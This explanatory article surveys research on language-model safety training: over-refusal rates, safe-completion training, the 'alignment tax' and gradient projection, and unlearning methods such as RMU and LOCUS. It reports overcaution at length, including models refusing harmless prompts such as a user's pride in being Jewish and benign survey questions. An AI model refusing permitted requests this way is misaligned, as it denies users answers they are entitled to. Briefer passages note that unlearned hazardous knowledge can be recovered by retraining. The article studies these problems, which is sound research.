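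Hasan and Biswas also found that words for some groups of people can trigger refusals. Llama-3-8B refused to reply to a user who expressed pride in being Jewish, saying the response might seem discriminatory. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Protection against real abuse was also uneven, with Airavata giving unsafe answers to 9% of harmful prompts about mental disability.

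### When the trade-off binds

A model can be thought of as giving every request a danger score and refusing those above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces refusals of harmless requests but lets through more harmful ones. Better training data can make the scores more accurate, so that fewer harmless requests score as dangerous. The trade-off can therefore hold for one combination of training data and methods, while a better combination reduces one kind of error without increasing the other.

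López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on refusals of political manipulation. Its refusal rate for such requests rose from 9% to 85%, and unsafe answers on three general tests fell from 26% to 0.14%. But its refusal rate on XSTest's harmless questions also rose, from 2% to 74%. Much of the improvement in safety probably came from the model refusing anything that looked suspicious.

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three recipes on the same model, using 500 ordinary requests from Alpaca and 313 harmful ones.

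| Safety training added to Qwen3-8B | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 73.6% |
| SafeChain | 11.0% | 40.7% |
| R2D | 71.8% | 98.5% |
| PreSafe | 10.8% | 95.5% |

Chen and colleagues' PreSafe refuses three percentage points fewer harmful requests than R2D, but also 61 points fewer harmless ones. It relies on their finding that some models that reason in writing before they answer are safer with the reasoning switched off. They train a small classifier to predict when a safe model refuses, then train the reasoning model to make the same decision before it starts to reason, and discard the classifier.

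The inventors of the winning method made this comparison. Refusing about one in ten ordinary requests would be unacceptable in a real product, although the model was no better before safety training. But all four rows start from the same model, so the large differences between them must come from the safety training.

López-Ávila and colleagues improved their own recipe by generating harmless requests on the same subjects as harmful ones in the training data. They used about 5,000 of these to teach the model what it should still answer. On new pairs, refusals of the harmless request fell from 33% to 4%, while refusals of the harmful one fell from 92% to 88%. The share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse therefore rose by about half, from 8% to 12%. The developer of a civics tutor might accept that increase, but a developer worried about biological weapons probably would not.

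When López-Ávila and colleagues replaced harmless answers from an outside collection with answers from the model itself, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15% to 5%, but unsafe responses rose modestly. They trained on a single specialised processor, so small teams could make such repairs. But the results come mainly from one model and one topic, and a developer would have to find the right pairs again for every new kind of misuse.

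### Refusing questions the model can answer

Over-refusal can also affect whole subjects. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models 864 questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They classed 29 questions as sensitive, on subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance, and 47 as benign. The instruction-trained models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones.

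Not all of these refusals are clearly mistakes. For example, a chatbot has some reason to decline the benign question of how important family is in its life. The difference between the rates is more informative, and it grew as training went on. The open model OLMo-32B refused 9.3% of the sensitive questions after supervised training, 18.6% after preference training and 35.7% after reinforcement learning. Measured against the surveys, the accuracy of the answers it did give rose slightly and then stayed level. Larger models weren't noticeably more or less prone to extra refusals than smaller ones, which again suggests that the training recipe is the cause.

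Zahraei and colleagues argue that models often contain the information needed to answer questions they refuse, an effect the researchers call the "alignment veto". A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, even when it is about to refuse. The survey answers were points on a scale, so the researchers used the probabilities of those points at the start of each refusal to calculate the answer the model would have given. On sensitive questions, these hidden answers scored 0.718 for agreement with the surveys, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.690 for the answers that models gave openly.

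That gap is small, and it disappeared when Zahraei and colleagues used a broader set of 222 sensitive questions. Their intervention inside the network is stronger evidence. They could move the refusal rate from 0% to 100% by changing the strength of an internal signal linked to refusal, and the model gave answers when they removed the signal. This is what one would expect if refusal training leaves knowledge in place. A user who is wrongly refused may therefore be losing an answer that the model could have given well.

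### Judging the answer instead of the request

Sensitivity to wording also leads models to answer harmful requests. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI gave the company's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about setting off a firework compound from a distance. One read like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it in full. The other asked more bluntly how to light the compound, and o3 refused. The information was equally dangerous in both cases, so judging the requests by their apparent intent led o3 to at least one wrong decision.

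OpenAI's alternative, safe-completion training, focuses on the model's answer. OpenAI rewrote its policy to restrict responses that would make wrongdoing materially easier. The model can now answer a question about car thieves' methods with a broad overview of well-known techniques, but not with working instructions. If the user states a harmful purpose, the model should still refuse, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

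In the supervised stage, the model sees the policy while it writes example answers, and then trains on those answers with the policy removed. It learns to choose between answering fully, giving only general guidance, and declining with an explanation and safer suggestions. In the reinforcement learning stage, one grading model scores each answer's safety, *s*, and another scores its helpfulness, *h*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

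$$r = h \cdot s$$

Suppose a complete answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and earns a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation without the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so training favours it. Useful alternatives and clear reasons for declining also count as helpful, so the model can earn a reward even when it must withhold everything the user asked for.

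OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. To compare it with refusal training, OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on others. Human reviewers judged a separate sample without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%.

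GPT-5, the first OpenAI product trained this way, scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 on safety for dual-use requests and 10 points higher for malicious ones. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 15% of them were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 43% of o3's. But GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the improvement can't all be attributed to safe-completion training.

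The gains in helpfulness need careful interpretation because the largest gain in the controlled comparison was on malicious requests, at more than a full point on a four-point scale. On these requests, the safe-completion model replaced bare refusals with explanations and suggestions. OpenAI's grading model gave a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal with concrete alternatives as much as 3. The gain was small on benign requests, which matter most for over-refusal.

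A legitimate user can still fail to get an answer. When GPT-5 was asked the engineering version of the firework question, it withheld the numbers and suggested consulting the manufacturer's data and a licensed professional. Even a licensed professional asking that question would have got less information from GPT-5 than from o3.

Later evidence is encouraging but indirect. In Zahraei and colleagues' survey test, GPT-5 refused hardly any more sensitive questions than benign ones and gave the most accurate answers to the sensitive ones. *ALTSTEER* (2026) pursues a more cautious version of OpenAI's idea. It keeps the existing boundary between answering and refusing, and steers the model towards explanations and constructive alternatives. That could make mistaken refusals more useful to users, but it isn't designed to make them rarer.

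## Does safety training lower a model's general ability?

Over-refusal costs users answers that the model could have given. Safety training can also worsen the answers the model does give, even to questions that have nothing to do with safety. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax, or the safety tax when they study reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as a subtraction:

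$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{before}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{after}})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\Phi$ for its score on a fixed set of general tests. A model that scores 70 before safety training and 65 afterwards has a tax of 5 points, and a negative tax means the score improved. The formula doesn't show why a score fell, because a model that refuses a maths problem gets the same zero as one that can no longer solve it.

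### Early measurements

The first measurements were reassuring. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, compared models' scores with and without 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant placed before each task. On two tests of Python programming, the conversations lowered the scores of small models but raised those of models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights. On a word-prediction test, they lowered scores slightly at every size. The intervention was mild and involved no refusal training, and the researchers warned that stronger ones might reduce ability more.

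*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, explained that the size of the alignment tax matters because developers may not adopt a technique that reduces ability too much. It described reinforcement learning from human ratings as a low-tax method. InstructGPT's training also included some of the original pretraining task, which helps preserve general ability but takes more computing power.

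### What 1,000 refusals did to a reasoning model

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found a far larger loss. They took s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights that other researchers had already trained to reason, and trained it for five passes on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals.

They did this with two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, which they built, the model's written reasoning is always "I should not answer this question!" and a short refusal follows. In SafeChain, a DeepSeek model wrote a long chain of reasoning about each request. The reasoning score below is the average of three tests of mathematics and science, and the last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

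| Version of the model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal was an easy fix in terms of speed, taking ten minutes on eight processors. It nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it also lowered the model's scores by more than reasoning training had raised them. SafeChain lowered scores by only 7 points, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions. On two other reasoning models, DirectRefusal lowered scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the score of one of those models by 8 points and made it no safer.

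Neither set of examples included harmless questions, so part of this tax may be over-refusal. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller version of s1.1 on DirectRefusal and found that it refused half of XSTest's harmless questions. Its answers to maths problems also differed greatly from the original model's, a difference they attribute to stock refusal phrases.

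### How a step towards safety can undo other learning

There is also a mechanism that needs no refusals. To decide how to change the weights, training computes the gradient of the loss, a list with one number per weight, giving how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased. To reduce the safety loss, training moves all the weights a small distance against the safety gradient $g_s$:

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\, g_s$$

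The developer sets the step size $\eta$. The same weights also help the model to do arithmetic and write code, so the step changes the loss on those tasks too. If $g_t$ is the gradient of a task's loss $L_t$, then for a small step:

$$\Delta L_t \approx \langle g_t, \Delta\theta \rangle = -\eta\,\langle g_s, g_t \rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries. The safety step also lowers the task loss when the dot product is positive, but raises it when the dot product is negative because the two gradients conflict.

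Suppose a model has only two weights, with a safety gradient of (3, 4), a task gradient of (1, −2) and a step size of 0.01. The dot product of the gradients is 3 × 1 + 4 × (−2) = −5, so a safety training step raises the task loss by 0.05. The increase comes from the second weight. Lowering it by 0.04 adds 0.08 to the task loss, while lowering the first weight by 0.03 subtracts only 0.03.

A technique called orthogonal projection removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient before the step:

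$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\langle g_s, g_t\rangle}{\lVert g_t\rVert^2}\, g_t = (3,4) - \frac{-5}{5}\,(1,-2) = (4,2)$$

The term $\lVert g_t\rVert^2$ is the dot product of the task gradient with itself, here 5. The new direction is at right angles to the task gradient (their dot product is 4 − 4 = 0), so the step leaves the task loss unchanged. The safety loss still falls by 0.01 × (3 × 4 + 4 × 2) = 0.20, which is 80% of the 0.25 reduction from the original step. This share would be smaller if the gradients conflicted more, and zero if they pointed in exactly opposite directions.

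This holds only "to first order", meaning that the calculation treats the loss as a straight slope. Real losses curve, and training takes many steps. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR2*, prove a limit on the tax that can build up anyway:

$$\text{total tax} \le \frac{C}{2}\sum_t \eta_t^2\, \lVert d_t\rVert^2$$

Here $d_t$ is the direction of step $t$, and $C$ bounds how quickly the gradient can change as the weights move. Smaller steps reduce the limit sharply because the step size is squared. But the proof covers only performance on the kinds of problems whose gradient the developer protects.

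### How well projection works

To protect a real model's many abilities, Sun, Zhang and colleagues compute gradients on small samples of general data, one chosen for helpfulness and another for truthfulness. They then remove the part of each safety training update that lies along those gradients. They tested this on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, using 10,000 safety examples in supervised training followed by preference training.

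Ordinary safety training lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 64.3 to 51.9. With projection, the score was 64.0 and the model was about as safe as after ordinary training. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that small models nearly always get wrong, fell from 3.3% to 0.5% after ordinary training and to 3.0% with projection. But projection did worse on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, where the score fell from 73.5 to 72.1 after ordinary training and to 70.6 with projection. On Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, projection recovered 14 of the 24 points lost on IFEval but made the model somewhat less safe, with one safety score falling from 59 to 46.

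A developer has to decide in advance which abilities to protect. In a separate trial with preference training alone, SimpleQA accuracy was 1.9% when the sample was chosen only for helpfulness and 3.4% when the researchers also protected truthfulness. The gradients also go out of date as the weights change. When the researchers computed them only once, SimpleQA accuracy was no better than with no protection. In supervised training, the method lengthened a run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Mixing in general data, the older remedy, took just over four hours.

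Sun, Liu and colleagues apply the projection formula only when the gradients conflict, and train on maths, coding and other reasoning problems at the same time. The three DeepSeek reasoning models they tested became much safer. The average score on five tests of maths, coding and knowledge rose from 45.9 to 47.4 for the model with 1.5 billion weights, fell from 65.5 to 64.8 for the one with 7 billion, and rose from 73.4 to 73.8 for the one with 14 billion.

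Those averages support the claim that safety training need not lower general ability much, but they provide less evidence about the effect of projection. When the researchers removed projection from the 7-billion model's training and kept everything else, a maths score fell from 93.1 to 90.6 and a coding score from 33.7 to 32.5. Removing the extra reasoning problems instead did at least as much damage. Even with both projection and the extra problems, the coding score was 6 points below its level before safety training.

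The 7-billion-parameter version in those tests also seems to have refused more harmless requests after safety training. Its safety scores match those of a version that refused 48% of harmless requests resembling harmful ones, up from 5% before training. Extra training on harmless requests cut that to 22%. Tests of maths, coding and knowledge alone don't measure this side effect.

### Safety examples in the model's own words

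Other researchers change the examples rather than the training step. In *Safety Tax*, training on SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of a model descended from DeepSeek's R1 by only 1 point. Huang and colleagues guessed that the drop was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the examples, so their reasoning resembled the trained model's own.

Xie and colleagues, who include the lead author of *Safety Tax*, tested that guess. They asked the model they were about to train to rewrite the reasoning and refusal in each DirectRefusal example in its own words, and kept the original if the result rambled or commented on the instructions. After training on the original examples, the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 fell from 57.8% to 18.5% on four reasoning tests. After training on the rewritten set, it fell to 48.7%, and its average safety score was 96.3%, compared with 99.5% for the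 originals. The 32-billion-parameter version fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the originals and to 60.1% with the rewritten set.

In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of examples at 600 and varied how many the model had rephrased. Its accuracy on competition maths rose from 29% with none rephrased to 66% with all of them rephrased. Its answers also stayed closer to those it had given before safety training. These results support the idea that unfamiliar examples cause much of the drop in accuracy, but they don't show how much of the drop comes from lost skill and how much from the model wrongly refusing to answer.

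One variant did not measurably reduce reasoning ability. Xie and colleagues left the 7-billion model's original weights fixed and trained a small set of additional ones on the rephrased examples, using a method called QLoRA that ran on a single processor. The reasoning score went from 57.8% to 59.2% and the safety score from 38.3% to 98.7%. This is about the closest that research on refusal training has come to a fix without side effects, but the result needs to be replicated. The same method with the original examples didn't change the safety scores at all, which is strange given how well those examples worked in full training.

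In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that even examples in a model's own words have a drawback, because supervised training gives every word equal weight although the decision to refuse happens almost at once. They compared a small model with a copy given safety instructions and found that the two differed most in the first ten or so tokens (words or pieces of words). Ordinary training therefore goes mostly into copying text that has little to do with the decision.

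The OPSA method has the model write its own answer to each request. A frozen copy of the model, with extra instructions to refuse harmful requests and help with others, then gives its probabilities for every next word of that answer. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's, so almost nothing changes where the two already agree. The reasoning score here averages five tests, two of them in coding.

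| Model | Reasoning, before → after | Harmful answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7 → 48.0 | 65.9% → 15.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4 → 72.0 | 49.2% → 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 → 86.6 | 27.3% → 1.9% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 61.2 → 60.9 | 73.3% → 32.3% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 73.0 → 71.8 | 54.8% → 8.8% |

Supervised training on the models' own answers lowered scores on the same tests by 0.7 to 7.4 points, so OPSA was better in every case. The apparent improvement in Qwen3-8B comes entirely from the two coding tests, while all three maths and science scores fell slightly. SafeChain training raised one of those coding scores by almost as much while making the model less safe, so better safety training probably isn't what improved the coding.

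### Does the tax shrink in larger models?

Within the Qwen3 family, safety training lowered the general ability of the smallest model but not the larger ones, which fits what Askell and colleagues saw in 2021. Other models don't reliably follow this pattern. The larger R1-Distill model lost more than the smaller one, and s1.1-32B lost 31 points after DirectRefusal training, though it is also a large model. How developers train a model seems to matter at least as much as its size.

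Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, taught models to behave well during pretraining and found a small loss of general ability. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text that included about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and behave well. On questions offering a good and a bad course of action, the share of bad choices fell from 45% to 9%. After identical post-training, the models trained with these documents averaged 45% to 47% on seven general tests, compared with 49% for the model trained without them. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base-model training lowered the average by about 2 points.

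Pretraining is so expensive that they ran each version only once, so some of that difference may be chance. The lesson also concerned what an AI system does on its own account, such as deceiving its developers or seeking power, rather than misuse, and the experiment didn't measure whether the models would help a person misuse them.

There are good reasons to doubt that safety training causes such large losses of ability in the most capable models. Huang and colleagues added refusals at the end of training, using supervised training and no further practice on reasoning tasks. They note that their result may not hold for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on R1 to improve helpfulness and harmlessness while continuing to refine the model's reasoning. A company with a large budget can also mix in general data and discard any version that scores badly.

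The closest test to the frontier comes from Sun, Liu and colleagues, who safety-trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. Its MMLU score fell by 1.3 points, from 86.6 to 85.3, but they report no other general test for it. R1 dates from January 2025 and is far behind today's best models. Outsiders usually cannot measure the change in those models, because companies often publish only the scores from after mitigation.

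Safety training could also reduce a frontier model's ability more than these tests show. The tests consist mostly of exam questions and short programs, and the strongest models already score close to the maximum on several of them, which makes a loss harder to detect. The steering experiment in *Constitutional adapters* hurt coding and the use of software tools more than exam scores. None of the training experiments here measured long tasks with such tools, where small losses could add up over many steps.

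## What is lost when a trained model is made to forget?

Developers use unlearning to remove the dangerous knowledge that refusal training leaves in a model's weights, but it is hard to do this without removing much else. The best methods for text models now lower scores on general tests only slightly, but image generators often lose the ability to draw things that resemble the removed concept.

### Raising one loss and holding down another

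An unlearning method needs two collections of text. The forget set covers what the developer wants the model to lose, such as papers on dangerous viruses, and the retain set covers what it should keep. Ordinary training lowers the model's loss, but unlearning raises it on the forget set while holding it down on the retain set. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, write this as a problem with a limit:

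$$\max_{\Delta W}\; L_{\text{forget}}(W+\Delta W) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{retain}}(W+\Delta W) - L_{\text{retain}}(W) \le \epsilon$$

Here $W$ stands for the weights, $\Delta W$ for the change to them, and $\epsilon$ for the most damage the developer will tolerate on the retain set. With a very small $\epsilon$, few changes are allowed and the model may forget little. A larger $\epsilon$ allows more forgetting but also more damage. The retain-forget frontier is the curve showing the most forgetting a method can achieve at each level of damage. Applying the same method more aggressively only moves a model along this curve, while a better method shifts the whole curve.

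The simplest method, gradient ascent, trains the model to raise its loss on the forget set. The loss on a word is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it, so the loss is 0.7 at a probability of one half, 4.6 at one in a hundred and 13.8 at one in a million. Because it has no upper limit, training has no natural stopping point and can go on changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the answer. A common variant, gradient difference, lowers the loss on the retain set at the same time.

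When Das and Roy removed only a little hazardous knowledge from three small models, the models kept 97% to 99% of their general ability with every method tested. Differences between the methods appeared only as more knowledge was removed, and general ability fell fastest with gradient ascent. A claim that a method forgets "without side effects" therefore means little without a measure of how much the model forgot.

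### Sending dangerous text to a random point

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the field's standard test of hazardous knowledge and a method for lowering scores on it. The test, called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, uses 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security as a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge itself. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25%.

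Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) targets the inside of the network rather than its answers. Each layer of a text model turns every word into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and passes it to the next layer. Before training, RMU picks a random direction $u$, scaled to length 1, and multiplies it by a fixed number $c$. The resulting point, $cu$, doesn't represent anything meaningful in the model.

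The developer then runs text from the forget set through the model and measures how far its activations at a chosen layer are from that point. Text from the retain set goes through both the model and a frozen copy of the original, and the developer measures how far apart the two sets of activations are. Training changes some of the weights to reduce a weighted sum of these distances:

$$L = \lVert h(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

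Here $h$ is the activation of the model being trained, $h_0$ is the activation of the frozen copy, and $x_f$ and $x_r$ are passages from the forget and retain sets. The developer chooses $\alpha$, the weight given to the retain set.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers and the random point was (6, 8). A passage about a dangerous virus, with activation (3, 1), is at a squared distance of 3² + 7² = 58 from that point. A training step that moves it to (4, 3) cuts this to 29. If the same step shifts the activation of a cooking recipe from (2, 5) to (2, 4), it adds $\alpha$ × 1 to the loss. Training therefore favours changes that move the virus passage and leave the recipe where it is. Once all the dangerous passages lie near one meaningless point, the later layers receive much the same input for any question about dangerous material.

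RMU, the state of the art in 2024, lowered scores on WMDP while the models kept their general ability in areas such as biology and computer science. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) also reports that RMU lowered scores on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions without greatly lowering those on MMLU, the broad academic exam. But it says that the method requires a lot of computation and that nobody can tell from the altered weights what has changed.

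RMU removes knowledge of entire dual-use topics, rather than only the dangerous facts, and aims to leave the model with a novice's grasp of them. The AI Safety Newsletter explains why in *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs*, which uses the method's original name, CUT. A forget set of truly hazardous information would itself be dangerous, since someone could leak or steal it. A virology student would presumably lose useful answers along with the dangerous ones, and an exam that covers dozens of subjects would barely show the loss.

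Li and colleagues chose not to try removing chemistry knowledge because they were less certain that the reduction in risk would outweigh the loss of general ability. Later work has kept RMU's basic design and refined it. Adaptive RMU, described in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), makes the distance of the random point depend on the size of each passage's original activation. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that pushing activations in a random direction ignores which features carry the dangerous knowledge, and that this matters most where harmful and harmless knowledge overlap.

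### What would count as forgetting?

Researchers also disagree about what unlearning should achieve. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that the word has a precise meaning which most work on language models ignores. Let $D$ be all the training data, $F$ the forget set and $\Theta_D$ the trained model. Unlearning succeeds if its result is close to a model trained from scratch on everything except $F$:

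$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathrm{Unlearn}(\Theta_D, F),\; \mathrm{Train}(D \setminus F)\big) \le \tau$$

Training involves chance, so "Dist" compares the range of models that each procedure can produce, and $\tau$ is the largest acceptable difference.

Under this definition, a model made to forget data should also lose some of the abilities it learned from them. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model that has learned from worked mathematical solutions its developer had no right to use. The developer could train it to fail on those problems, and a test on them would show perfect forgetting. But if the solutions also taught the model to solve other hard problems, their influence would remain. The model may keep that wider skill only if a model trained without the solutions would have it too.

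The same definition can also require a model to keep answering questions about the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues explain that a model retrained without that set may still get some of these questions right because it learned the same thing from other examples. Deleting one article about photosynthesis would hardly change what a model knows about photosynthesis. They call this kind of deletion "untraining" and use "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept, where the comparison is a model that saw no example of it. The two papers therefore use "unlearning" for different tasks, although both judge success against a model that never saw the relevant data.

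Exact deletion of a list of documents is poorly suited to preventing misuse. A recipe for a nerve agent may survive in documents that nobody listed, and deletion also removes ordinary chemistry that the model learned from the listed documents, which the developer usually wants to keep. The developer wants a model that knows a great deal of chemistry and nothing about weapons, and retraining might never produce one. Someone also has to decide which knowledge to remove. Yoon and colleagues ask whether "forgetting" bomb-making should cover only step-by-step instructions or broadly relevant chemistry as well. The choice of retain set reflects one answer to that question, and so partly determines what a study counts as collateral damage.

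The critics' objection to how unlearning is measured is stronger than their objection to the vocabulary. WMDP tests whether a model fails certain questions, which shows that knowledge has been suppressed, not that it has been removed. Knowledge that a model seems to have lost can often be recovered. A few tests compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the data to be forgotten. TOFU does this with a small, exactly specified forget set, but some later studies used its questions without the comparison. For a leading model, the comparison would require the same expensive retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. Only data filtering directly produces a model trained without the data, because it excludes that data from the start.

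### Which facts survive

Some facts a model has learned are linked to hundreds of others, and some to almost none. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested whether these links predict which facts a model still produces after unlearning. Their framework, SKEB, covers the Harry Potter novels and the US senators of 2000 to 2010. For each subject they mapped people, places and events, linking those that appear together in the books or in Wikipedia articles. The Harry Potter map has 1,296 entries and the senators' map 1,550.

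They scored each question by the entries it names:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{n} \text{freq}(n) \times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)}$$

Here $\text{freq}(n)$ is the number of mentions of entry $n$, and $\text{hops}(n)$ is the number of links between it and the nearest especially prominent entry. A question that names one prominent character and one minor character two links away scores 1 + 0.85², about 1.72. Shah and colleagues call this score entanglement, though it describes the source texts and is only a proxy for structure inside the network.

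They asked four models, with 2.7 to 13 billion weights, 1,200 questions on each subject before and after two kinds of unlearning. One, WHP, trains the model to continue passages about the subject with generic text instead of specific facts. The other, GA+KL, applies gradient ascent to the forget set and penalises changes in the model's predictions on the retain set.

Before unlearning, the models recalled well-connected facts better, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51 between connectedness and recall. After WHP, the correlation fell to between 0.16 and 0.33, so well-connected facts were still the most likely to survive. After GA+KL, it was negative in all eight combinations of subject and model, at −0.14 to −0.25, so the facts with the most connections were the most likely to be lost.

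Shah and colleagues attribute the reversal to shared weights. A well-connected fact relies on weights that also support many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent disturbs those weights repeatedly as it works through the set. WHP trains the model to give a new answer instead of the old one and leaves more of the underlying knowledge intact. The largest model's results fit this account. It answered 55.5% of the senator questions correctly before unlearning, 50.6% after WHP and 29.4% after GA+KL.

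After GA+KL, the stronger method, questions with high scores were more likely to get fabricated answers, whereas in the original model and after WHP they were less likely to. A model that has "forgotten" a prominent senator may therefore invent a voting record, which is worse for the person asking than a reply of "I don't know" would be.

These correlations are consistent but weak. Those after GA+KL account for only about 2% to 6% of the variation in recall, so they are little help in predicting recall of any one fact. Shah and colleagues also reworded questions to raise or lower their scores, and recall moved in the direction they had predicted for each method. They present this as proof of cause, but they raised a score by naming an extra person or bill, which could also act as a clue, and the rewording didn't change the facts in the model. A more direct test would vary how entangled the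 knowledge itself is.

### Editing a small part of the network

LOCUS, Das and Roy's method, first locates where a model handles a dangerous subject, rather than pushing activations somewhere random. It uses pairs of questions, one hazardous and one harmless, that match in topic, length and structure. Das and Roy copy the activation of one component from the harmless run into the hazardous run and measure how far the model's preference for the correct answer falls. They also copy activations in the other direction. They then narrow the search among the components that matter most, from whole layers down to individual blocks of weights.

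The next step finds what distinguishes the hazardous member of each pair. Subtracting one activation from the other gives a direction, and over many pairs a few directions recur. In Das and Roy's main analysis, eight of them explained about 76% of the variation. The researchers then compare these with the directions that ordinary text uses at the same place in the network:

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\cos^2\theta_i$$

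Here $r$ is the number of hazardous directions, and each $\theta_i$ is an angle between the set of hazardous directions and the set of ordinary ones. The result is 0 if the two sets are at right angles and 1 if the hazardous directions lie entirely within the ordinary ones. The measured values were between 0.19 and 0.32, so the two kinds of knowledge were partly separate. LOCUS removes only the part of the hazardous directions that is at right angles to the ordinary ones.

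Finally, 100 short training steps raise the loss on hazardous questions. These steps change only selected weights and use the same orthogonal projection that protects general ability in some kinds of safety training. The whole process took 32.5 minutes on one processor for Qwen3-8B, so the fix is easy in terms of speed.

The results for that model are below. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the next word of ordinary text, so lower is better.

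| Version of Qwen3-8B | WMDP score | MMLU score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.1% | 67.4% | 8.42 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.8% | 56.8% | 14.85 |
| Gradient difference | 41.3% | 60.2% | 11.20 |
| Representation-based method | 42.9% | 62.5% | 9.85 |
| LOCUS | 38.9% | 64.9% | 8.91 |

The model forgot slightly more with LOCUS than with gradient ascent, and its MMLU score fell by 2.5 points instead of 10.6. Das and Roy also combine five general tests into one measure of how much of its original ability the model kept, and report 95.8% for LOCUS and 87.4% for gradient ascent. Applying their formula to the individual scores they report gives the same figure for LOCUS but about 79% for gradient ascent. The error, if it is one, understates the advantage of LOCUS, but it is a reason to treat the comparisons with some care until other researchers repeat them.

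Removing one dangerous subject had little effect on the others. Removing biology took the WMDP biology score from 64.8% to 37.8%, while computer security went from 61.7% to 61.2% and chemistry from 59.9% to 59.3%. The results for two smaller models were similar. However, Das and Roy removed each subject from a separate copy of the model, so the 38.9% in the table is an average over those copies. They don't show what happens when all three subjects are removed from the same copy.

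They also report no separate score for harmless biology after the removal of dangerous biology, where one would expect the most damage. MMLU includes some biology, but a total over all its subjects could hide a large loss there. Some of the target knowledge also remained, since a score of 38.9% is still 14 points above guessing. In one experiment, trying to remove more by raising the share of editable weights in the chosen components from 1% to 5% lowered the WMDP score by only another 2.4 points, while general ability fell from 96.1% to 91.8% of the original.

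LOCUS slowed recovery. After 25 steps of further training on 100 biology questions, the version treated with gradient ascent had recovered to 61.0%, close to its original score, while the LOCUS version had reached 44.5%. After 100 steps, the LOCUS version was at 58.4%, having regained about three-quarters of what it had lost. Das and Roy therefore claim that LOCUS makes a model more resistant to recovery, not that it permanently deletes knowledge.

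### How an image generator loses a concept

In an image generator, the forget set can be as short as one phrase. Stable Diffusion, the open-weight model used in most of this research, starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture appears. A text encoder first turns the words of the request into lists of numbers. At each step, cross-attention layers determine how much each region of the picture draws on each word, and they supply what the word contributes as a list of numbers called a value. In the request "a red car beside a tree", the value for "car" carries much of what makes its region of the picture look like a car.

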